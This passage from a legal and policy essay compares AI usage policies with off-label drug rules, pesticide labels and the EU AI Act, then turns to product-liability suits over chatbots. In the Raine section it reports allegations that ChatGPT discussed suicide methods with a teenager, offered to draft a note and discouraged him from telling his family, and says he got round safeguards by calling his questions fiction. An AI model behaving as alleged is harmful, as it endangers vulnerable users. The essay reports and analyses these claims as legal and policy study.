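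Lawmakers can require evidence for a developer's stated uses even when no doctor is involved, because that duty falls on the seller whoever the buyer is. But without a doctor, uses beyond the stated ones have one less safeguard. Lawmakers could partly replace it by letting certain deployers, such as hospitals, override reliability restrictions once they have tested the model for the use and accepted responsibility for it. Under a related EU rule, a deployer that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties.

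### What sellers may truthfully say

The ban on off-label promotion has faced First Amendment challenges, and similar limits on AI developers would too. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for unapproved uses, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into commerce. In *United States v. Caronia* (Chin, 2012), a divided federal appeals court in New York threw out the conviction. According to *Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds* (Brownlee, Taylor and Gould, 2012), the court held that the government cannot prosecute drug makers or their representatives "for speech promoting the lawful, off-label use" of an approved drug. The court reasoned in part that if doctors may prescribe a drug off-label, the government should not keep truthful information about that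 use from them.

The ruling was narrow. Bexis (2012), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, warned that it had not made truthful off-label promotion legal. The ruling reversed one man's conviction and did not order the FDA to do anything. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Invalidates Misbranding Conspiracy Conviction on First Amendment Grounds* notes that the court also left open whether prosecutors could use promotional speech as evidence of a drug's intended use.

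Three years later, the drug company Amarin sued the FDA before starting its off-label promotion. The FDA had approved Amarin's drug Vascepa for people with very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and the company wanted to tell doctors about a study in people whose levels were persistently high. The FDA argued that protecting such speech could "eviscerate" its approval regime. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce, Judge Paul Engelmayer answered that Congress created that regime in 1962, before modern First Amendment law on commercial speech existed.

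Engelmayer ruled that the FDA could not base a misbranding prosecution on truthful, non-misleading speech about this use. But he did not let Amarin decide what counted as truthful. He reviewed the company's proposed statements closely, using revisions and extra disclosures that the FDA had suggested (Arnold & Porter, 2015). He also limited his approval of the wording to "information presently known" (Justia, *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, 2015), so it might no longer apply if a new study made the same wording misleading.

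The FDA's January 2025 guidance aims to give doctors access to the science on unapproved uses of authorised products without letting companies advertise those uses freely. A company may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbook material and similar publications about such uses. The studies must be scientifically sound, and the company must include the recommended disclosures. If the company follows the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to treat the communication on its own as evidence of a new intended use. The agency is more cautious about presentations that companies write themselves, because no independent publisher is involved. The FDA's page still marks the guidance as not for current implementation, pending a White House budget office decision on its information-collection provisions.

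Separate rules cover what companies may tell insurers and other payors. Cooley's *What Can You Tell Payors Preapproval?* (2026) describes draft guidance that would let companies give payors study results for a product the FDA has not yet authorised. Companies would have to disclose the product's status and the study's limitations, and they could not characterise the product as safe or effective.

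A law against truthful statements about restricted AI uses could be even harder to defend than the FDA's rule. Selling a device for an unapproved use is illegal, so the FDA can argue that it treats promotion as evidence of an illegal sale. In the United States, no general law requires approval before a company sells an AI model for a new use, so there would usually be no illegal sale to prove. *Caronia* protects only speech about lawful uses, and the *Amarin* opinion (Shook, Hardy & Bacon copy) repeats that condition. Truthful speech about a use that merely breaches a developer's contract would probably meet it, because such a use is generally still lawful.

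The strong version of the labeling proposal would change this by making unauthorised sales illegal. The weak version largely avoids the problem because it requires developers to disclose evidence instead of forbidding them to speak. American courts have generally accepted requirements to disclose facts in commerce more readily than bans on truthful speech, though they strike down some of those requirements.

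The FDA's guidance is a workable model for sharing evidence with professional deployers. A developer that forbids unreviewed medical advice could still send hospitals a promising study, along with its limitations and a reminder of the restriction. The guidance would work much less well for consumers because it relies on readers who can judge a study's strengths and weaknesses.

### AI products that drift out of scope

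Even doctors may not know enough to depart safely from the label of an AI device. Davis points out that states don't require knowledge of AI for a medical licence, and that it can be difficult to tell why an algorithm reached its answer. Kim wanted the FDA to consider uses beyond the one a maker proposes. Davis would go further and require makers to consider foreseeable off-label uses during FDA review and explain the dangers in the user manual. A Washington court had already held that the maker of a surgical robot must warn the hospital as well as the surgeon about dangerous uses.

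Davis wants the FDA to impose this through a binding rule rather than nonbinding guidance, with a review perhaps every five years. The FDA and FTC would work together on security and on making algorithms easier to understand. State medical boards would set professional standards for using AI and could require doctors to take courses on it, while specialty boards could require more of doctors who use AI devices heavily.

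The manual is the most useful of these ideas, since a course can't teach a radiologist how often a particular tool misses tumours in a new group of patients. The maker or the hospital has to measure that. Davis's approach suits a device with one main function and a few obvious related uses. The maker of a medical chatbot could list the most likely off-label uses, but not all of them.

Unlike most off-label prescribing, a chatbot conversation can also move outside the product's scope without anyone deciding that it should. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explored this problem at a workshop on 5 February 2026, part of its AI Airlock programme for testing how to regulate medical AI. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views, which are not MHRA policy. The delegates discussed two real products but ran no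 tests.

The first product, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest risk class. Delegates struggled to define when it would stop merely documenting a consultation and start supporting a diagnosis. They thought closer integration with health records would make its errors more dangerous. They also worried that clinicians who found the notes accurate would stop checking them, which would make the product less safe without changing its formal purpose.

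Numan, a digital health provider, planned to have its wellness chatbot, Nu, explain people's blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would come close to being a medical device once it interpreted someone's own data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. A suggestion to walk 10,000 steps is ordinary lifestyle advice, but some delegates saw it as medical advice when given to a patient taking obesity medication.

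Wording was another possible boundary. Delegates regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease." A developer could easily evade such a rule by training a chatbot to hedge every answer, while its users relied on it just as much.

The delegates considered disclaimers inadequate and wanted technical limits, such as confining a chatbot to predefined topics or disabling diagnostic answers. They also suggested that makers check customer reviews for signs of unintended use, and that clinicians act as "smoke detectors," since patients may not notice when a product has gone beyond its intended use. Makers of borderline products could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product isn't a medical device and how they stop it from becoming one.

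Workshop delegates pointed out that users can get around strict limits. If Nu refuses to interpret a blood test, for example, the user can paste the results into a general chatbot that will. The delegates therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether. That would protect the regulated products but also deprive people of useful explanations, and the workshop produced no evidence on whether the benefit would outweigh the loss. Publishing reliability data for general chatbots would interfere less with their users.

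### Pesticides, where the label binds the user

American pesticide law gives users much less freedom. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act forbids anyone to use a registered pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling." This applies to homeowners as well as farms. The Act allows some departures, such as using less than the labeled dose where the label doesn't forbid it. Only certified applicators and people they supervise may use the most hazardous products, and they must follow the label too.

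The difference makes sense because pesticide spray drifts onto neighbours' land and residues stay on food, so a farmer could gain from a double dose that harms other people. Animal drugs are an intermediate case. A veterinarian may depart from the label, but only under federal conditions meant partly to protect people who eat the meat.

| Product | Who may depart from the stated terms | Main limit on the seller's claims |
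|---|---|---|
| Medical device | A health care practitioner treating a patient | No promotion of unapproved uses |
| Animal drug | A veterinarian, under federal conditions | No promotion of unapproved uses |
| Pesticide | Nobody, apart from exceptions in the Act | Claims must match those made for registration |
| AI model with a usage policy | A customer with the developer's permission | General advertising law |

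Like pesticide labels, AI usage policies restrict what the user does. But the Environmental Protection Agency reviews a pesticide's label and safety data before registering the product, and federal law then makes the label binding. A developer writes its usage policy alone, can change it at will and can enforce it only through a contract or licence. If the law enforced every term of a usage policy as it enforces pesticide labels, a customer could face a government penalty for training a rival model on Claude's outputs.

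Which model fits better depends on who would be hurt by a mistake. Lending, sentencing and weapons are more like pesticides, since the people at risk have little say in the decision. Clinical work is closer to off-label medicine, since a licensed professional acts for a patient. A person asking about their own rash is more like the buyer of an over-the-counter cream. There is a good case for binding the user when a use puts other people at risk, but the rule should come from a public authority. If legislators want banks to review automated loan refusals, they should require it directly instead of giving legal force to Anthropic's policy, which the company can change.

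## Intended purpose and excluded uses in the EU AI Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will soon require businesses in the European Union to follow an AI seller's instructions when they use AI for purposes that lawmakers consider high-risk. The Act applies ideas from product-safety law to AI in general, including intended purpose, the EU counterpart of intended use. It is therefore a good test of whether a stated use can still be checked against evidence when the product is a general-purpose model.

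Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. Deployers also have some duties, but the Act does not count private users as deployers, so someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash has no duties.

### Purpose and misuse

Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use," as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation.

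The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose very similarly. Its definition refers to the label, the instructions, the manufacturer's promotion and the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence for its device. A device's purpose therefore has to appear in the same document as the evidence for it. The AI Act's definition refers instead to technical documentation, which providers only have to write for high-risk systems. An ordinary chatbot's purpose depends mostly on its terms and marketing.

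Both EU definitions rely on what the seller has written or said, whereas the FDA can also infer a use from a product's design or the circumstances of its sale.

Use outside the intended purpose is reasonably foreseeable misuse if it may result from human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, that a provider could reasonably expect. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs and later uses it to evaluate staff for promotion. That would be misuse even if the retailer had good reasons, because the term doesn't imply wrongdoing.

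### How purpose makes a system high-risk

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under existing EU product law. Diagnostic software is usually in this group because it is a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services such as credit.

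Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes those for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Accuracy doesn't affect the classification, just as an inaccurate blood pressure cuff is still a medical device. A model sold for ranking CVs is in this category even if it ranks them badly, but the same model sold only for summarising meetings is not.

Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as software that only sorts documents before a person reads them, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance treats candidate-ranking tools as high-risk even when a person oversees them. Human oversight is one of several requirements the Act sets for high-risk systems, whereas under Anthropic's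 usage policy, review by a qualified person makes many high-risk uses permissible.

ADVANT Nctm notes that under the draft, software whose failure could endanger people, such as software that operates lift doors, can be a safety component regardless of what its provider intended.

### Accuracy figures in the instructions

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that resemble the label Gerke proposed for medical AI. They must include:

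- the intended purpose,
- the level of accuracy that the provider found in testing and that deployers can expect, with the metrics it used,
- known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy,
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which the intended use, or reasonably foreseeable misuse, could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights,
- where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

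The duty to consider misuse gives the provider of a high-risk system some responsibility for the uses it forbids. If the seller of the shop-job software bans its use for promotions but could expect customers to try it, the seller must evaluate the risks and warn about them. But the seller doesn't have to measure how accurately the software picks people for promotion.

Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must also assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and, for most Annex III uses, tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them. These duties make deployers more like a farmer using a pesticide than an American doctor, who may depart from a device's label. But unlike the farmer, a deployer can use the system for a different purpose if it takes on the provider's duties.

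### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or other company becomes the provider of a system if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

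Schnurr's retailer also feeds performance reviews and attendance records into its software, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably amount to a substantial modification if they weren't anticipated in the original assessment.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider, where relevant, to supply technical documentation, give access for testing, and inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes." The amendments also added fines for failing to do so. For a large company, these can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

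However, under Article 25, the original provider doesn't have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and it doesn't have to give a reason. A developer with test results showing that its model ranks applicants unfairly could forbid that use and keep the results from an employer that ignored the ban. The weak version of the labeling proposal would instead require developers to disclose evidence when they restrict a use because the model is unreliable.

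This exception is defensible, because a small company that sells chat software shouldn't have to help a customer prepare a compliance file for a use its contract forbids. But telling the customer about known failures would take much less work than supplying documentation and technical access, so lawmakers could have kept that part of the duty.

The exception is also badly drafted. Read literally, it cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that relieves the original provider of its role. But the exception then mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, so a court would probably apply it only to those duties.

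### An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a developer sells a general chatbot to businesses. The developer markets it for drafting emails and analysing spreadsheets, and the terms of use forbid using it for hiring decisions. A logistics company nevertheless sends the chatbot 2,000 CVs through an API, using a standard prompt, and interviews the fifty applicants it ranks highest.

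The logistics company has given the chatbot a purpose listed in Annex III, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system in this way. The developer's ban doesn't reduce the employer's duties. As the provider, the employer must:

- assess and manage the risks, including the risk of discrimination,
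- test the ranking and document its accuracy,
- design a way for people to oversee it,
- complete a conformity assessment, which it may do itself for a hiring system,
- register the system in an EU database.

It is still the deployer too, so it must keep logs and tell applicants that it uses the system.

The developer owes the employer no help under Article 25, because it excluded high-risk uses in advance. It can end the contract, and it keeps any separate duties it has for the underlying model. Other laws, such as the EU Product Liability Directive, govern compensation for injuries.

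The employer therefore has to show that the ranking is accurate enough, but the developer has much of the information needed to do that. The employer could test the chatbot on old applications, or change the names on CVs to see whether the ranking changes, but it couldn't inspect the training data or learn which tests the model had already failed. A careful employer would probably give up and buy a tool sold for hiring, though a careless one might never realise that it had become a provider.

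Another part of Article 25 might help the employer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model or system used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with no exception for uses the supplier excluded. The developer would reply that it never agreed to supply a hiring tool, and it would be odd for an authority to make it sign an agreement supporting a breach of its own terms. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which might settle the point.

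### Terms that the marketing contradicts

In this example, the developer's marketing matches its terms. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May for consultation, deal with developers whose marketing does not match their terms.

In the Commission's view, a provider that presents its system as broadly useful must consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses. Otherwise, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. Any limits should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials." The table applies this to the chatbot.

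| What the developer does | Is the chatbot high-risk when sold? | Who is the provider when an employer ranks applicants? | What must the developer tell the employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes all high-risk uses, with consistent marketing | No | The employer | Nothing about hiring under the duty to cooperate |
| Excludes hiring in its terms but advertises CV ranking | Yes | The developer | Full instructions, including accuracy |
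| Markets the chatbot for any business task and excludes nothing | Yes, if hiring is a feasible and foreseeable use | The developer | Full instructions, including accuracy |

Under the draft, a developer that markets its chatbot broadly and never mentions hiring would have to produce evidence of how well the chatbot ranks job applicants, though its silence wouldn't count as a promise that the chatbot ranks them well. This is fair, because the developer could have excluded hiring with one sentence. Unfortunately, it also gives developers a good reason to add that sentence to every policy, whatever their test results.

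DLA Piper (2026) objects that the draft effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which may make the high-risk classification hard for developers to avoid. The law firm points out that many developers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. But this makes the Commission's position on contradictory marketing look reasonable, since a regulator can fairly conclude that a company advertising its system for CV screening intends it to be used that way.

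The Commission's draft guidelines are more open to challenge on the meaning of intended purpose. Article 3 defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, without the reference to reasonable foreseeability that appears in its definition of misuse. The Commission would use foreseeability to help determine intended purpose, so a foreseeable use that the provider never mentioned could count as intended. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

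If the Court agreed with the Commission, the duty to share known failures would rarely apply to general chatbots. A provider could usually keep a chatbot out of the high-risk category only by clearly excluding high-risk uses, and doing so would normally end the duty too. The duty would matter more for narrower products, such as a document-sorting tool that an employer adapts to rank CVs.

### What developers must document about their models

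The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, roughly its term for foundation models. Under Article 53, a developer must prepare technical documentation and supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. Both sets of documents must include the model's acceptable use policy. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both requirements unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

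Neither requirement obliges a developer to justify a restriction. The documentation for the AI Office must describe the developer's tests of the model and their results, but the tests don't have to cover the restricted uses. A developer could submit a policy that forbids using the model for hiring decisions, and report test results only for mathematics and coding.

The information developers must give other companies comes closer, because it must let them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer that knows its model ranks applicants unfairly would struggle to argue that this isn't a limitation. But the duty covers the model in general and is the same whether or not the developer restricts the model's use in hiring. It also doesn't require the developer to test for unknown failures in hiring.

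Developers of models with systemic risk must do further evaluations for large-scale dangers, such as help with making weapons. These evaluations would not normally measure how often a model misjudges a CV.

### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendments postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 25 and 26.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original list of banned practices |
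| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, apart from those on high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

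The logistics company would therefore have no provider duties for its ranking tool until December 2027. Even then, the rules will generally cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The delay is partly due to a shortage of agreed technical standards for complying with the rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The Act shows how lawmakers can tie evidence requirements to an AI product's purpose, but it is too early to tell whether companies will produce good evidence or regulators will check it.

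### Whether purpose suits a general model

The main criticism of the Act's approach is that a general model has no single purpose. Schnurr makes a version of this argument in a paper for the think tank CERRE, part of a series to which CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft contributed support or input. When someone modifies a purpose-built hiring tool, a regulator can compare the new use with the one the provider assessed. For a general chatbot, there is usually no such assessment.

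This makes small departures hard to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. Recruiters still rank applicants themselves, but they use it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. It is unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn a great many deployers into providers. A high threshold is also a problem, because a detailed comparison of candidates can influence a recruiter almost as much as a ranking.

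AI agents make the problem worse. An agent told to organise interviews, with access to a company's email and calendars, might decide which applicants to invite. Nobody would have chosen to use it for selection, but Article 25 is written for companies that make such choices.

Frequent updates also cause problems, even for systems with a clear purpose. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of the risk estimator retrains it and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarm may then perform worse, even though nobody changed it, because its provider tested it with the old estimates.

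The best reply to the criticism is that somebody usually does choose a purpose, which makes useful testing possible. A developer can't test a model for every job at every employer, but the logistics company knows which jobs it is filling and what its applicants are like, so it can at least test the ranking it plans to use.

This reply works for the logistics company's tool and for products that companies openly sell for hiring. In those cases, a general underlying model doesn't prevent lawmakers from requiring evidence for a stated use, consistent with premise 3. The reply doesn't help much with the agent or with the recruiters who gradually move from summaries to comparisons. It also lets a developer that excludes a use withhold what it knows.

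In one area, the EU's rules already depend on more than a system's intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not sell a system whose purpose is to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals to the amendments list usage restrictions as one possible safeguard, along with training a model to refuse and filtering its output. The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so a ban in the terms of service would rarely be enough.

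Lawmakers could use the same approach to require developers to show that a chatbot resists other forbidden uses. This would be harder to apply to hiring, because a forbidden request can look just like a harmless one. A filter that stopped recruiters from ranking applicants might also stop a careers adviser from comparing sample CVs in class.

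## Liability when a restricted use was foreseeable

Regulators look at a product's stated uses before anyone gets hurt, while courts usually get involved after an injured person sues. The seller may then argue that its rules forbade what that person was doing. OpenAI made this argument in November 2025 in response to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. American courts usually don't accept it as a complete defence, because sellers must plan for predictable uses of a product, including some that the instructions forbid.

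### When a product is defective

Product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary by state. Many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, lawyers and academics.

Suppose the adult blood pressure cuff can squeeze hard enough to injure a small child's arm, and the box says "Not for children." A parent uses it on a three-year-old anyway, and the child is hurt. The family could make two main claims:

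- **Design defect.** A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the cuff was not reasonably safe without it. A pressure limit that cost a few cents would be a good example.
- **Failure to warn.** The maker knew or should have known of the danger and gave no adequate warning. "Not for children" might be inadequate, since a parent could take it to mean only that the readings will be wrong.

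California, where many of the ChatGPT suits are, has two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Placing this burden on the maker could matter a lot for AI because the developer has most of the test results. Plaintiffs usually also sue for negligence, arguing that the company didn't take reasonable care.

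### Misuse, warnings and terms of service

The cuff's maker could reply that the parent misused it. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. A parent trying an adult cuff on a sick child is not extraordinary. The Restatement's example of misuse that a maker needn't design for is climbing the back of a chair to reach a high shelf. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what the maker pays, because juries in most states can divide responsibility by percentage.

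A usage restriction makes it harder for a developer to argue that a use was unforeseeable, since a developer that forbids a use has thought of it. The restriction may still help the developer show that the user was careless.

A good warning doesn't necessarily excuse a bad design either. Under the 1998 Restatement, a maker that can reasonably remove a danger should do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant risk. People overlook warnings, forget them or get distracted. Under the Institute's 1965 Restatement, sellers could assume that people would heed a warning, and a product that was safe for those who did was not defective. Some courts still rely on that rule, which would help the cuff's maker considerably.

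Under the 1998 Restatement, the seller of a new product can't use a disclaimer or waiver to defeat an otherwise valid claim for personal injury. A clause in the terms of service limiting OpenAI's liability would therefore do little to block such a claim if ChatGPT is a product, but it could protect OpenAI more if ChatGPT is a service.

### Warning a professional instead of the user

Makers of prescription drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who weighs the risks for each patient. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary rule. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to apply it in full to a company that had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women. The company could no longer assume that patients were relying on their doctors alone.

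A developer that supplies a hospital has a reasonable case for similar treatment. California already lets a supplier warn a knowledgeable buyer if it can reasonably rely on that buyer to pass the warning on. But the developer would have to tell the hospital how the model fails, unless the hospital already knew or should have known.

Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms has no intermediary. OpenAI also promotes health uses directly to the public, much as the New Jersey company promoted its implant.

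### Whether a chatbot's answer is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. The court added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot that gives medical advice partly resembles both the encyclopedia and the software.

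The best-known ruling on chatbots comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had been exchanging romantic messages on the company's app, Character.AI, with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the app was defective and had contributed to his death.

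In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to Rinkerman (2026), *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, her main rulings were that product liability law could apply to the app, that Garcia could pursue Google as a component maker, and that Garcia had adequately alleged that the defendants owed her son a duty of care. Conway limited the product claims to defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it. Weak age checks could therefore count as a defect even if the words of a particular message could not.

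The point about Google could matter to any company whose model is inside someone else's product. But Garcia alleged that Google had been closely involved in creating this chatbot, so the point doesn't make every foundation-model developer liable for every deployer's chatbot.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, which left the defendants free to raise the argument again. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that she rejected the argument, which makes her ruling sound more final than it was. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately.

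Rinkerman notes that a ruling of this kind assumes, without deciding, that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

The free-speech argument deserves more attention than it got in *Garcia*. People have an interest in receiving information, and a developer facing damages for every bad answer might refuse to answer lawful and useful questions about drugs or suicide. Conway's distinction is a sensible compromise in principle because a court can require better age checks without telling a company which ideas its chatbot may express. But the distinction is hard to apply when the alleged defect is how the company trained the model to answer.

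Section 230, a federal law from 1996, is the other possible barrier. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, such as a user's post on a forum. The law doesn't protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Developers can answer that the model only recombines what users and websites supplied. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the law's protection, but his remark wasn't a ruling. The more natural reading seems to be that Section 230 doesn't protect such content, at least when the chatbot gives advice instead of quoting a website.

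### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the model he was using, GPT-4o, became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, offered to draft a suicide note and discouraged him from leaving a sign for his family to find. They claim design defect and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

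The allegations about OpenAI's internal rules matter most for its defence. According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly told the model to help users who raised the subject feel "heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation, but not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The family says Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

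If this is true, OpenAI's terms forbade users to seek advice about self-harm while OpenAI instructed the model to stay in conversations about it. The family could argue that the old practice of refusing was a safer design, and OpenAI would have difficulty calling it impractical after using it. But OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal isn't safer, because it might leave a suicidal person more alone.

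OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) quotes OpenAI's claim that the harm was due, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use." OpenAI cited its rules against seeking self-harm advice, bypassing safeguards, and use by minors without a parent's consent, as well as a clause telling users not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth." It also argued that Section 230 barred the claims. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* expressed disbelief that the company would base any part of its defence on a breach of its terms.

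The rest of the answer was about causation, and these claims too come only from OpenAI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's account that Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

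Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

"Unforeseeable use" is the hardest part of OpenAI's answer to defend. OpenAI named the use in its own policy, and if ChatGPT offered crisis resources more than 100 times, OpenAI had presumably trained it for such conversations. A better version of the misuse argument is that Adam evaded the safeguards. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* points out that, by the family's account, he routinely evaded them by telling ChatGPT that his questions were for fiction. This could persuade a jury to assign him some of the responsibility. But pretending to write fiction is such a familiar trick that OpenAI could have expected it.

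OpenAI's causation argument is more promising. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions. Even if the family proves a defect, it must show that the defect was a substantial cause of Adam's death. Since January 2026, California has barred AI developers from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and argue that others were at fault.

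The rulings since OpenAI's answer have been procedural. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' shared allegation that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

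In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix report that four more suits followed on 14 October and that the group behind them expects them to join the coordinated cases.

In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the estate's suit in favour of a state case about the mother's death, because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

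### Medical advice and a shooting

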